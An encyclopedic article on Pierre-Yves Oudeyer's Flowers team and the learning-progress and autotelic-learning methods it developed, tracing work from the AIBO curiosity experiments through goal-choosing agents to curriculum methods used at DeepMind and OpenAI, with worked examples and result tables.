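# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's students, the Flowers team and the spread of learning progress

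## Learning progress and the start of the Flowers team, 1991 to 2014

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer is a French researcher who works across artificial intelligence and cognitive science. Since 2008 he has led the Flowers team in Bordeaux, part of Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. The team builds robots and programs that learn in stages, roughly as young children do, and uses the same models to study how people learn. It is known mostly for two ideas. The first, learning progress, is that a learner should practise whatever it is getting better at. The second, autotelic learning, is that an agent can set its own goals and learn to reach them.

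Oudeyer came to Inria from the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris, where he was a permanent researcher from 1999 to 2007. He began the work on learning progress there with Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner, using Sony's robot dog. Flowers continued the work with the help of a European Research Council grant that Oudeyer won in 2009, and his first doctoral students on the team turned it into a method for robots with many joints.

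### Learning progress in one example

Learning progress is the recent change in how well a learner predicts something or succeeds at a task. For example, a learner with five tasks would compare its success rate on each task over the latest stretch of attempts with its rate over the stretch before.

| Task | Earlier | Recent | Progress | Absolute progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
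| A, improving | 10% | 40% | +30 | 30 | 60% |
| B, mastered | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| C, too hard | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D, guessing a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| E, being forgotten | 80% | 60% | −20 | 20 | 40% |

The last column divides practice in proportion to absolute progress, the size of the change whether up or down. The changes add up to 50 points, so A gets 30/50 of the time and E gets 20/50. A learner that counted only improvement would spend all its time on A and let E decline further. The rule has a weakness with task C, because a learner that never tried C would not find out if it later became learnable. Working algorithms therefore reserve some practice for random choices.

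Task D is the reason to make a machine curious by rewarding it for progress rather than for surprise, meaning errors in its predictions. A learner rewarded for surprise soon stops trying C, because it comes to expect failure, and stops trying A and E once it has mastered them. But it keeps tossing the coin forever, because the coin never becomes more predictable. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined robot that stays in front of a screen of static forever. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives a more physical example, in which a surprise-seeking robot might keep running into a wall at speed because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

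However, progress on the coin is zero only in the long run. With ten tosses in each stretch, luck alone makes the two success rates differ by about 18 points on average, nearly as much as the real loss on E. With a hundred tosses in each, the average difference drops below 6 points. Longer stretches reduce the effect of luck but take longer to show a real change, so every version of the method has to compromise between reliability and speed.

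### From Schmidhuber's grid to a robot on a play mat

The idea of rewarding improvement in prediction came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, who published it in 1991 in his work on artificial curiosity. As Oudeyer and colleagues describe it, an agent moved about a two-dimensional grid with four possible actions and earned reward when its predictions improved. This sped up learning even where parts of the grid were pure noise. The agent measured progress by comparing its error on a situation just before and just after experiencing it once. One experience is a small sample, so chance could distort the result. The comparison also fails for a learner that memorises each example, because it will appear to improve on anything it has just seen, including noise. On a grid the same situation recurs exactly, which never happens to a robot with continuous sensors.

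Other early models, including one by Kaplan and Oudeyer themselves, tracked the robot's average error over time, regardless of what it was doing. A robot could therefore earn a reward just by switching from a difficult activity, such as grasping, to an easy one, because its average error would fall.

The 2007 paper added an algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, that measures a robot's progress separately for each kind of activity, even though nobody has told the robot what the kinds are.

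1. The robot stores every experience: its sensor readings, the motor command it gave and the sensor readings that followed. At first all of these belong to one region.
2. When a region holds more than a set number of examples, the algorithm cuts it in two along one sensor or motor dimension. It picks the cut that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor, trained only on that region's examples. After every action, the squared difference between the predicted and the actual reading goes onto the region's list of errors.
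4. The algorithm averages the errors over two windows of the list, one recent and one starting typically 15 entries further back, with a smoothing parameter of about 25. Progress is the drop between them:

$$L = \bar{e}_{\text{earlier}} - \bar{e}_{\text{recent}}$$

5. To act, the robot draws up a list of candidate commands, finds the region into which each would fall, and picks the command whose region has the highest recent progress. In a fixed share of cases it acts at random instead.

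In this version, a region where predictions are getting worse has negative progress, so the robot avoids it and would not practice task E in the table.

The first test of the algorithm used a simulated two-wheeled robot that could emit sounds near a toy. Sounds in one frequency band made the toy move at random, which the robot could not learn to predict. Sounds in a second band made the toy jump to the robot, which was trivial to predict. Sounds in a third band stopped the toy, so the toy's distance from the robot depended on how the robot set its wheels. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the second band, then moved to the third, and it largely ignored the first. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the toy's distance in the third band about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, although it was slower at the start because it spent its early steps on the second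 band.

The better-known test put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, and five continuous numbers controlled these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. Nothing in the program linked biting to the bitable toy. In the run the paper describes in detail, the robot first acted at random, then only looked around for a while, then bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions. After that, it bit the right toy and, last of all, bashed the right one.

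One run took most of a day, so the researchers trained a model of the mat on several thousand real actions and used it to simulate 200 more experiments. Every simulated robot reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% reached one of successful bashing. The full sequence, from looking to misdirected actions and then well-aimed ones, appeared in 34% of runs. The researchers did not program this sequence, but their design choices influenced it. Biting has three parameters and bashing has four, and the robots usually took up biting first. The mat also returned to rest after each action, so the robot did not have to plan ahead.

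### Baranes and the move to goals

Adrien Baranès, one of Oudeyer's first doctoral students at Inria, set out to make the algorithm useful for robots with many more degrees of freedom. In *R-IAC*, Baranès and Oudeyer (2009) presented a more robust version and recast curiosity as a form of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks its own training examples. They argued that learning progress suits spaces with large unlearnable parts, where the usual active-learning rule, sampling wherever error or uncertainty is highest, works badly.

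R-IAC still explored by choosing motor commands and predicting their effects. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, describe two problems with this approach. The method has to sample each part of the space densely enough to compare progress there, which is practical only up to nine or ten motor dimensions. It also wastes effort on redundant movements. A robot may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it would do better to learn to push it in ten directions.

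Their answer, SAGG-RIAC, which they had outlined in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration for Active Motor Learning in Robots* (2010), reverses the order of events. The robot first picks an outcome, such as a position for its hand, and then tries to produce it. What it tracks is competence, written Γ, which is 0 when it reaches the goal and more negative the further away it ends up. The algorithm takes over R-IAC's way of dividing a space into regions, but applies it to the space of goals where R-IAC had applied it to the space of motor commands. It places each cut so that the two sides differ as much as possible in interest. The interest of region *i* comes from the last ζ goals tried there:

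$$\text{interest}_i = \frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\sum_{\text{older half}}\Gamma \;-\; \sum_{\text{newer half}}\Gamma\right|$$

Suppose the robot has tried 20 goals in a region, and its average competence was −0.8 over the first ten and −0.5 over the last ten. The sums are −8 and −5, so the interest is 3/20, or 0.15. A fall from −0.5 to −0.8 would give the same interest, because Baranes and Oudeyer used the absolute value of the difference. They chose it so that a robot would return to skills it had lost, for instance after part of its body broke.

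The robot then picks its next goal by one of three rules:

- In 70% of cases it draws a region with a probability proportional to that region's interest minus the lowest interest of any region, and takes a random goal inside it.
- In 20% it takes a random goal from the whole space.
- In 10% it draws a region by interest and sets a goal close to the one it has managed worst there.

The main experiments used a simulated arm whose hand moved in a plane. When the arm had 15 joints and could reach most of the goal space, both methods that chose goals beat both methods that chose motor commands. Learning progress applied to motor commands did worse than random movement. Picking goals by progress was better than picking them at random, but the larger gain came from choosing goals instead of motor commands. When the goal space was 100 times larger than the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC was the only one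 of the four methods that learned well, because random goals were nearly always impossible to reach.

When the goal space was 400 or 900 times the size of the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC did worse than random movement. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still had to give the robot at least rough limits. A person also had to define the goal space, a problem that Oudeyer's later students took up with deep learning. Because SAGG-RIAC used the absolute value of the change in competence to measure interest, a fall in competence counted as interesting too. Early in one run, the arm therefore aimed almost only at unreachable places, where its average competence was falling. This stopped once competence there settled at a low level, but meanwhile it helped the algorithm mark off the unreachable regions.

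On a real arm with eight joints and cheap motors that added about 20% noise to each movement, the robot found the limits of its reach after 57 goals. A simulated four-legged robot had to learn how to set the 24 continuous numbers that controlled its gait so that it reached a given position and heading. After 10,000 trials it had reached positions up to 7.5 units to the side, compared with 2.5 for the methods that chose motor commands. In a third set-up, a simulated arm cast a fishing rod with a flexible line, which is very hard to model by hand. After 1,000 casts that touched the water, SAGG-RIAC placed the float more accurately than random casting did. Its error rose slightly after 6,000 casts, when it discovered new movements that led to familiar spots and for a while confused them with the movements it already knew.

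### Whether people follow learning progress

After his doctorate, Baranes joined the laboratory of Jacqueline Gottlieb, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who studies attention and curiosity, and later became a research engineer at Google. With Gottlieb and Oudeyer, he published experiments on how difficulty and novelty affect which games people freely choose. The experiments did not determine whether people track their own progress or simply like tasks of medium difficulty, as both often lead to the same choices.

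A later study from the same collaboration, *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), separated the two. It analysed data from 382 people who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn a player saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned the answer. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. The second family had an extra, irrelevant feature, and in the third the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth the food was random. Everyone played each family 15 times, then chose which family to play on each of 250 further turns. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

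Players who expected a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. Those without a goal spent 23% of their turns there and chose the easiest family most often, 33% of the time. So people do fall into the noisy TV trap, and telling them to learn made them spend more time in it.

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value that combined the player's recent success rate (PC, for "percent correct") with absolute learning progress (LP), both measured over the last 15 guesses:

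$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP$$

They then fitted the two weights to each player. The model with both signals was the best for 71% of the players with a test and 74% of the others. Its average AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was 492, against 693 for random choice. The best simpler model for each player was only about 22 points worse, so roughly nine tenths of the improvement over chance did not require combining the two signals. The evidence for progress as an additional influence is the remaining tenth.

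The fitted weights also varied widely. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was below 0.1 in both groups, with a standard deviation above 0.6, so many players must have steered away from progress. A window of 15 guesses is also so short that luck alone would produce about 14 points of apparent progress on the random family. The clearest sign that the signal matters is that 64% of players whose choices mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out their own errors. However, the researchers sorted the players afterwards, so the comparison cannot show that following progress caused the better learning.

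Support has also come from a group in Nijmegen that does not include Oudeyer. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022) that people stayed longer with a sequence of events while they were making progress on it, and that expected progress and novelty both influenced where they went next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues reported the same two influences in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), a study of 102 four-year-olds who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game.

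Progress in performance cannot fully explain why people persist at a task, because they also persist at tasks they have never got right. Someone who tries the combinations of a lock one by one fails every time until the last, but each failure leaves fewer combinations to try. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Molinaro, Colas and colleagues tested whether people take this hidden progress into account. Their 175 participants played alchemists who chose, over 144 turns, which of six potions to attempt and in what order to add the ingredients. For each potion, their model tracked the share of possible recipes still untried, which dropped to zero once the player found the right one.

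A model that combined this quantity with past performance fitted best, with 63% of the weight across participants. The version with ordinary learning progress had 12%. People tended to pick unsolved potions with few recipes left to try. The game suited the hypothesis because its recipes never changed and early successes were rare, so ordinary learning progress stayed at zero for long stretches. The quantity in the best-fitting model is also closer to a distance from the solution than to a rate of improvement. It assumes a list of possible answers that can run out, which is true of the lock but not of learning to walk.

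Molinaro and colleagues kept the sign when they measured ordinary learning progress, as the 2007 algorithm did, whereas Ten and colleagues used the absolute value, as in SAGG-RIAC. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the signed version wrongly describes how people behave, because it predicts that they will turn away from a task that suddenly becomes unpredictable. They cite an experiment in which exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task. They also point out that the field has no agreed formula for learning progress and call for experiments that compare the rival versions on the same task.

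## Students who built agents that choose their own goals, 2012 to 2022

Baranes's robots chose their own goals, but only within one space defined by a person, such as the positions a hand might reach. Five later members of the Flowers team extended the method. Clément Moulin-Frier applied it to speech, and Sébastien Forestier applied it to tool use. Cédric Colas trained a single neural network to pursue several kinds of goal, and Rémy Portelas used learning progress to choose training environments for simulated walkers. Tristan Karch, working with Colas, built an agent that invents goals by recombining words.

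### Moulin-Frier and early speech

Moulin-Frier joined Flowers as a postdoc and later became a permanent researcher. In *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* (2014), Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer asked whether curiosity could explain why infants learn to use their voices in stages. Their simulated learner had a physical model of the vocal tract and a model of hearing, and it could hear other speakers. It practised the sounds it was getting better at.

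According to the overview *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, the learner first gained control of phonation (producing voice), then made unarticulated sounds and finally proto-syllables. The speech around it had little influence at first and more later. The simulated vocal tract probably contributed to this order as much as the drive for learning progress did, because a learner that follows progress starts with the sounds its body can make most easily.

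The model measured progress in a new way, which Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) describe in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*. It clustered recent attempts by target, success and time. For each cluster it calculated the covariance between time and success, which is positive when later attempts go better than earlier ones. For example, four attempts that score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in turn have a covariance of 0.175 with time, while four that all score 0.6 have a covariance of zero. The learner ignored clusters with negative covariance, chose among the rest with probability proportional to their covariance, and drew its next target from the chosen cluster.

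In 2014 Moulin-Frier also published Explauto with Pierre Rouanet and Oudeyer, who describes it as a library for modelling and simulating curiosity-driven learning in virtual and robotic agents. It is open-source and written in Python, so other laboratories could run the team's methods.

### Forestier and the use of tools

A robot rarely discovers how to use a tool by accident, because it has to get several things right in a row before anything happens. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) proposed a solution in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*. Forestier defended a thesis on tool use and speech in 2019. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) published a much longer version of the 2017 paper under the same title, with tests in three environments.

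In their framework a goal is any function that scores a whole attempt. It can therefore combine several wishes, such as moving a ball towards a target while keeping it away from the walls. Each object in the scene has its own space of goals, and the robot repeats the following loop:

1. It chooses an object. In 80% of cases the choice depends on its recent progress in moving each object, and in the other 20% it is random.
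2. It picks a random goal for that object, such as pushing a joystick to the left.
3. It searches its memory for the past attempt that, in a similar situation, came closest to this goal, and repeats the movement with random changes. It makes changes only from the moment when the object started to move in the earlier attempt, so it keeps the part of the movement that got hold of the tool.
4. It records what happened to every object. If it aimed for one joystick and knocked another, it now has a starting point for goals that involve the other joystick.
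5. In one attempt out of five it leaves out the random changes and compares the result with what it achieved for the most similar earlier goal. The difference is its progress on that object.

In the main physical test, Poppy Torso, a 3D-printed humanoid, moved one arm with four joints in front of two joysticks. The right joystick controlled a toy robot that could push a tennis ball. The ball's speed controlled a light, and the ball set off a sound when it touched the edge of its arena. Eight of the 15 objects were distractors that Poppy Torso could not influence.

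Nobody told the robot to move the ball. To measure exploration, the researchers divided the possible results for each object into cells and calculated the percentage of cells the robot reached. The table gives the median over the runs.

| What the robot practised | Left joystick | Right joystick | Ball | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goals for the ball only | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
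| Goals for all objects at once | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goals for a random object | 18 | 11 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Goals for an object chosen by progress | 22 | 18 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Goals in an order set by a person | 26 | 17 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Robots that practised only with the ball hardly ever moved it, because nothing led them to touch the joysticks. Those that explored every object discovered some objects while practising with others. They hit the right joystick in 3.3% of their attempts at goals for the left one, and moved the toy robot in 23% of their attempts at goals for the right one.

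Most of the gain came from giving each object its own goals. Choosing objects by progress then doubled coverage for the light and more than doubled it for the sound, but made little difference for the ball. In a simulated version with sticks and toys, Forestier and colleagues found that choosing by progress helped because there were distractors. Without them, choosing objects at random worked about as well.

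The rule for varying movements had an even larger effect in that simulation. When the random changes affected the whole movement, the robot moved a stick in only 7% of the attempts aimed at it, compared with 95% under the rule in step 3. Its coverage of the stick's possible positions fell from 62% to 13%, whereas choosing objects at random lowered coverage only to 37%.

In a third environment, built in the video game Minecraft, an agent had to find a pickaxe, break blocks with it and push a cart along a track. The order set by a person gave a higher median than learning progress for every object. After training, the researchers asked the agents to move the cart to particular places. Agents that had followed learning progress achieved 11% of these goals, compared with 9% for agents that had chosen at random and 17% for agents that had followed the order set by a person. Neither difference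 from learning progress was statistically significant. An agent can therefore discover many effects without learning to produce them on request.

### Colas and one network for many goals

Forestier's humanoid repeated movements from a library, a method that works badly when objects start in unfamiliar places. Colas, a doctoral student of Oudeyer and Olivier Sigaud, instead used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm on four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on another.

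The arm had one goal-conditioned policy, a network that takes the current goal and the state of the scene as inputs. The goal input specified the kind of goal and its details, such as the coordinates of a target. Because all four kinds of goal shared the network, what the arm learned about reaching could help it push. It needed about 250,000 episodes to learn the four skills, compared with about 450,000 for a version with a separate network for each kind of goal.

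The agent also learned from its failures through hindsight experience replay. An attempt that pushes a cube to the wrong place is still a good example of how to push it there, so the algorithm often replaces the original goal in memory with the place the cube reached. CURIOUS extended this across kinds of goal. For example, it could use an attempt at stacking to train pushing.

To measure progress on each kind of goal, the agent used 10% of its episodes to test itself on random goals. The probability of choosing kind *i* out of *N* was

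$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where *LP* is learning progress and ε is the share of random choices. Suppose ε is 0.4 and the four kinds show progress of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The agent then chooses them with probabilities of 55%, 25%, 10% and 10%. It used the same probabilities to decide which skills to train from memory.

A single network is prone to forgetting, because training on one skill can overwrite another. In one run, the arm's success at placing the cube dropped after about 80,000 episodes. The drop raised the absolute value of the agent's learning progress on that skill, so the agent went back to practising it. The researchers could not trigger forgetting at will, so they simulated a faulty sensor that shifted the perceived position of one cube. Agents that chose what to practise by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier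 performance after 43,000 episodes, while those that chose at random took 78,000. This is good evidence that the agent detects and repairs a sudden loss, but a slow loss of several skills at once would be harder to detect.

To test the effect of impossible goals, Colas and colleagues added up to seven kinds in which the arm had to push cubes that were out of its reach and moved at random. With all seven, an agent that chooses at random spends only 36% of its time on goals it can achieve. The advantage of choosing by progress grew with the number of impossible goals. However, the tests compared progress only with random choice, so they do not show whether it is better than, for example, a preference for goals of medium difficulty.

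Colas, Karch, Sigaud and Oudeyer then reviewed the field in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey published in a journal in 2022. The word autotelic combines the Greek for "self" and "goal". The survey uses it for "agents that generate their own goals and learning signals", and excludes agents that pursue only goals given to them. An autotelic agent is both intrinsically motivated and goal-conditioned.

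The definition does not specify how much of a goal has to come from the agent. CURIOUS chose its targets and calculated its own rewards, but its programmers had defined the four kinds of goal and what counted as success in each.

### Portelas and a teacher for walking robots

Portelas instead used learning progress to choose training environments. A separate program, the teacher, chose them for a student without access to the student's inner workings. The student was a simulated two-legged walker, and the teacher set the height and spacing of the stumps on its track. Many settings were impossible for the walker, and the teacher was not told which.

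Portelas and colleagues called their teacher ALP-GMM, short for "absolute learning progress Gaussian mixture model". A Gaussian mixture describes a cloud of points as a small number of overlapping clusters, each densest at its centre. The teacher works as follows:

1. It sends the student to a track and notes its score. It then finds the most similar earlier track and takes the absolute difference between the two scores as progress. If the walker scored 50 before and scores 120 now, progress is 70.
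2. After every 250 tracks, it fits mixtures of two to ten clusters to the latest 250 settings together with their progress, and keeps the mixture that fits best after a penalty for complexity.
3. It picks a cluster with a probability proportional to its average progress and draws the next track from it. One track in five is random.

This is close to the method Moulin-Frier used for speech, but it also counts falling scores and compares each track with the whole history instead of a recent window. The table shows the percentage of test tracks that the standard walker mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs. The right-hand column gives the results when the teacher could also choose much taller stumps, most of them impossible.

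| Teacher | Stumps up to height 3 | Stumps up to height 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6 | 34.3 |
| Moulin-Frier's method | 33.3 | 24.1 |
| Baranes's R-IAC | 32.1 | 20.5 |
| Random tracks | 18.2 | 12.6 |

Portelas and colleagues also wrote a curriculum by hand, which started with easy tracks and moved to harder ones whenever the walker did well enough. This curriculum outperformed the other methods for a walker with short legs, which mastered over 20% of the tracks, compared with 14.9% under ALP-GMM. Most tracks were impossible for that body, so knowing where the easy ones were helped a lot. A four-legged walker could learn almost every track, and choosing tracks at random worked as well as any other method.

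On harder tracks made of hexagons, with 12 settings to control, the four-legged walker ended at 80% under ALP-GMM and 68% under the hand-written curriculum, which had led for the first 20 million steps. On the stump tracks, the hand-written curriculum stayed on the hardest tracks once it reached them, and the walker forgot the easier ones. A curriculum that sometimes returned to the easier tracks might have done better.

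ALP-GMM also has a weakness with tasks whose results depend on luck. It takes the absolute value of each difference in score before averaging. A task that scored 0 or 100 at random would show an average progress of 50 forever, and the teacher would keep choosing it. R-IAC averages first, so most of the luck cancels out. The walking experiments did not test this, because tracks with the same setting differed only slightly.

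The team then compared ALP-GMM with six other teachers in *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), using variants of the stump tracks and a new environment called Parkour. On the stump tracks, ALP-GMM did about as well without expert knowledge as with it. By contrast, OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, which starts from one easy task and gradually widens the range, did no better than random choice when it wasn't given that starting task. When it was, it ranked among the top three on three of the five challenges.

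Parkour was much harder. Its terrain had ceilings to climb along and water to swim in. Each simulated student had the body of a walker, a fish or a climbing chimpanzee, and the teaching algorithm received no information about which. ALP-GMM was among the best teaching methods, but with every method the walkers mastered less than 60% of their test tracks, the fish less than 50% and the climbers at most 1%.

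Romac and colleagues showed that a climber could learn well when they restricted it to a suitable part of the environment, so the teachers had failed to find that part. A teacher can't use learning progress to choose tasks when almost every attempt fails.

### Karch, Colas and goals made of words

All of these systems could pursue only the kinds of goals that someone had defined. Other members of the team, Adrien Laversanne-Finot and Alexandre Péré, had used neural networks to learn goal spaces from images. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* that such networks produce goals resembling what the agent has already seen.

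Their solution came from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who studied how young children talk to themselves during play. Jean Piaget had described this speech as a commentary on what the child was doing. Vygotsky found that children also used it to make plans and set themselves new goals, and that they talked more when the task was harder. Language is well suited to setting new goals because a speaker can combine familiar words to describe something that has never happened. People also use language to pass on the experience of earlier generations, so those around a child influence which goals the child can think of.

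The system they built, IMAGINE, controls a hand in a simple two-dimensional world with three objects at a time, such as a dog, a cactus or a sofa. The hand can move, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. After each episode, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved, in phrases such as "grasp red cat". The partner gives no orders or rewards. The agent learns from these descriptions to judge whether a sentence is true of a scene, and it uses this judgement to reward itself.

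The agent invents new goals by swapping words. If it knows both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable and can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". About 45% of the goals it invented were achievable. The others included growing a lamp, and the agent tried giving food to furniture.

The researchers held back some achievable goals, which the partner never described. Agents that invented goals reached 76% of these, compared with 51% for agents that did not. For example, the partner described growing animals, which accept food or water, but never growing plants, which need water. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often, but its own judgement of success accepted only the attempts with water. Once it started to set itself the goal of growing plants, it gradually switched to water.

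Inventing goals helped only under certain conditions. The network had to process each object separately. With a standard network, agents succeeded about 15% of the time whether or not they invented goals. Goals made of random words did not improve success on the undescribed goals, and neither did a version of the method that produced more impossible goals. The partner also made the task easier by placing the objects the agent needed in the scene. The partner's descriptions mattered most early in training. Agents that heard them only in the first tenth of training still did better than agents that heard them throughout but did not invent goals.

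The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use language to go beyond the goals it has heard described. It is weaker evidence about culture, because the partner was a program with a fixed grammar and the researchers wrote the word-swapping rule. IMAGINE chose among its goals at random, without measuring learning progress, so by 2020 the team was developing its two main ideas separately as well as together.

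Colas made the argument about culture the theme of his thesis, *Towards Vygotskian Autotelic Agents*, and later worked with language models. By September 2025 he was working with Joshua Tenenbaum and Jacob Andreas at MIT on agents that learn from people and other sources by writing programs. He argues that to keep acquiring new skills, agents will need to live among their peers and humans and take part in a shared culture.

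### CARL, an autotelic agent as experimenter

Moulin-Frier, now at Inria and the engineering school INSA Lyon, has returned to goal-choosing agents with Oudeyer and others. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) presents CARL, an agent that learns to create and steer moving patterns in a simulated world called Lenia.

Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step it takes a weighted sum *u* of the cells around it and changes by

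$$0.1\left(2e^{-(u-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}-1\right)$$

where μ and σ are fixed for a given world. A cell gains 0.1 if *u* equals μ, stays the same if *u* is about 1.18σ away from μ, and shrinks if *u* is further away than that. Some groups of cells, called solitons, hold together under this rule and can glide across the grid. They are sensitive to disturbance. A patch of random changes can turn a soliton, dissolve it, make it spread over the whole grid or transform it into a different stable pattern.

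CARL intervenes while the simulation runs, whereas most earlier methods for exploring such worlds set the starting conditions, ran the simulation and observed the result. CARL picks a goal at the start of an episode, and at each step its goal-conditioned policy observes the grid and raises or lowers the values of a few cells. Lenia's rule then updates the grid, and the agent's reward depends on the goal it picked.

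CARL created stable solitons under a wide range of update rules, more often than simpler rule-of-thumb methods did. It also learned to redirect existing solitons with few interventions, and could do so under update rules it had not been trained on. A person could guide a soliton through a maze by giving directions such as left or up, which CARL turned into changes to individual cells.

Cvjetko and colleagues hope to apply the method to more realistic models of biology. They compare it with medicine, where the aim is often to return the body to a healthy state that it can maintain by itself. A living body would be a much harder test, because an experimenter cannot observe all of it at every step or easily repeat an experiment thousands of times.

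## Use and criticism of learning progress outside the team, 2015 to 2026

Other laboratories used learning progress mainly to build automatic curricula, which choose training tasks to suit the learner's current ability. Two groups published such methods in 2017, one from DeepMind and one with OpenAI, and both credited Oudeyer. OpenAI tried the idea on a much larger scale in 2021. In 2023, researchers who had built on OpenAI's version raised the best-known objection, that a learner can make progress forever on tasks that are not worth learning.

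### Two curricula in 2017

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) takes the term "learning progress" from the 2007 paper by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner. Its method draws on a 2012 paper by Manuel Lopes and Oudeyer, which treated the choice of what to study as a bandit problem, similar to a gambler's choice among slot machines. A bandit algorithm favors the options that have given the best rewards, but keeps trying the others in case their rewards change. In the 2017 paper, the options are tasks, and the reward is the network's progress on the chosen task per unit of processing time.

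The simplest of their measures, prediction gain, is the drop in the network's error *L* on an example *x* when it trains on that example once:

$$\nu = L(x,\theta) - L(x,\theta')$$

where θ and θ′ are the network's weights before and after. Schmidhuber's 1991 measure had the same bias towards whatever the learner has just seen. Graves and colleagues worked out the size of the distortion. To a first approximation, prediction gain equals true progress plus the variance of the training signal, so of two tasks with equal progress it favours the more erratic one. Testing the network on a fresh example from the same task removes this bias but adds noise. In their experiments with ordinary training, the biased measure was the more consistent of the two.

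Graves and colleagues also tried measuring the growth in the information a network stores in its weights. One test had 169 tasks, each requiring the network to repeat a sequence of up to 13 items up to 13 times. With the best of these measures, the network learned the hardest task about twice as fast as with random choice of tasks, while a network that practised only the hardest task learned nothing. On 20 question-answering tasks, prediction gain beat random choice, but several other measures did no better than random choice or did worse. They suggest that random choice does well because the tasks on which a network is improving fastest have the largest effect on its weights anyway.

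Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) developed a very similar method at the same time, during internships at OpenAI, and described it in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*. They credited the principle to another 2007 paper by Oudeyer and Kaplan. They measured progress as the slope of the learning curve. In one version, the algorithm fits a straight line to each task's last ten scores and favours the tasks with the steepest lines. Like Baranes and Oudeyer, they used the slope's absolute value, which improved almost every version they tried.

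With this method, a network learned to add nine-digit numbers faster than with the best hand-written curriculum. When the two numbers could have different lengths, the hand-written curriculum was hard to beat, and random choice also did well. In a Minecraft maze with walls and lava, the method matched a hand-written curriculum, while an agent that practised only the full maze made no progress. The maze result comes from three runs, and Matiisen and colleagues discarded some unsuccessful runs.

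### OpenAI's Minecraft study

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) gave an agent five minutes to obtain a requested item from a set of 107 Minecraft items. These ranged from dirt, which lies on the surface, to diamonds, which require a long series of tools. The researchers counted an item as learned when the agent succeeded in more than 5% of attempts.

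They measured progress as the gap between two moving averages of success, which widens when performance changes and closes once it settles. The fast average moves part of the way towards each new result, and the slow average moves part of the way towards the fast one. Suppose both start at zero, each covers a tenth of the remaining distance at every step, and the agent suddenly starts to succeed every time. The fast and slow averages are 10% and 1% after one step, 65% and 30% after ten, and 99% and 97% after fifty.

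Before taking the gap, the researchers passed both averages through a function that stretches differences between low success rates:

$$LP = |f(p_{\text{fast}}) - f(p_{\text{slow}})|, \qquad f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{p+0.1(1-2p)}$$

| Slow average | Fast average | Plain gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
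| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The first few successes with a new item therefore count for much more than improvement on a familiar one. The third row represents an item the agent is forgetting. The curriculum gave about 90% of practice to the roughly 20% of items with the largest weighted gaps.

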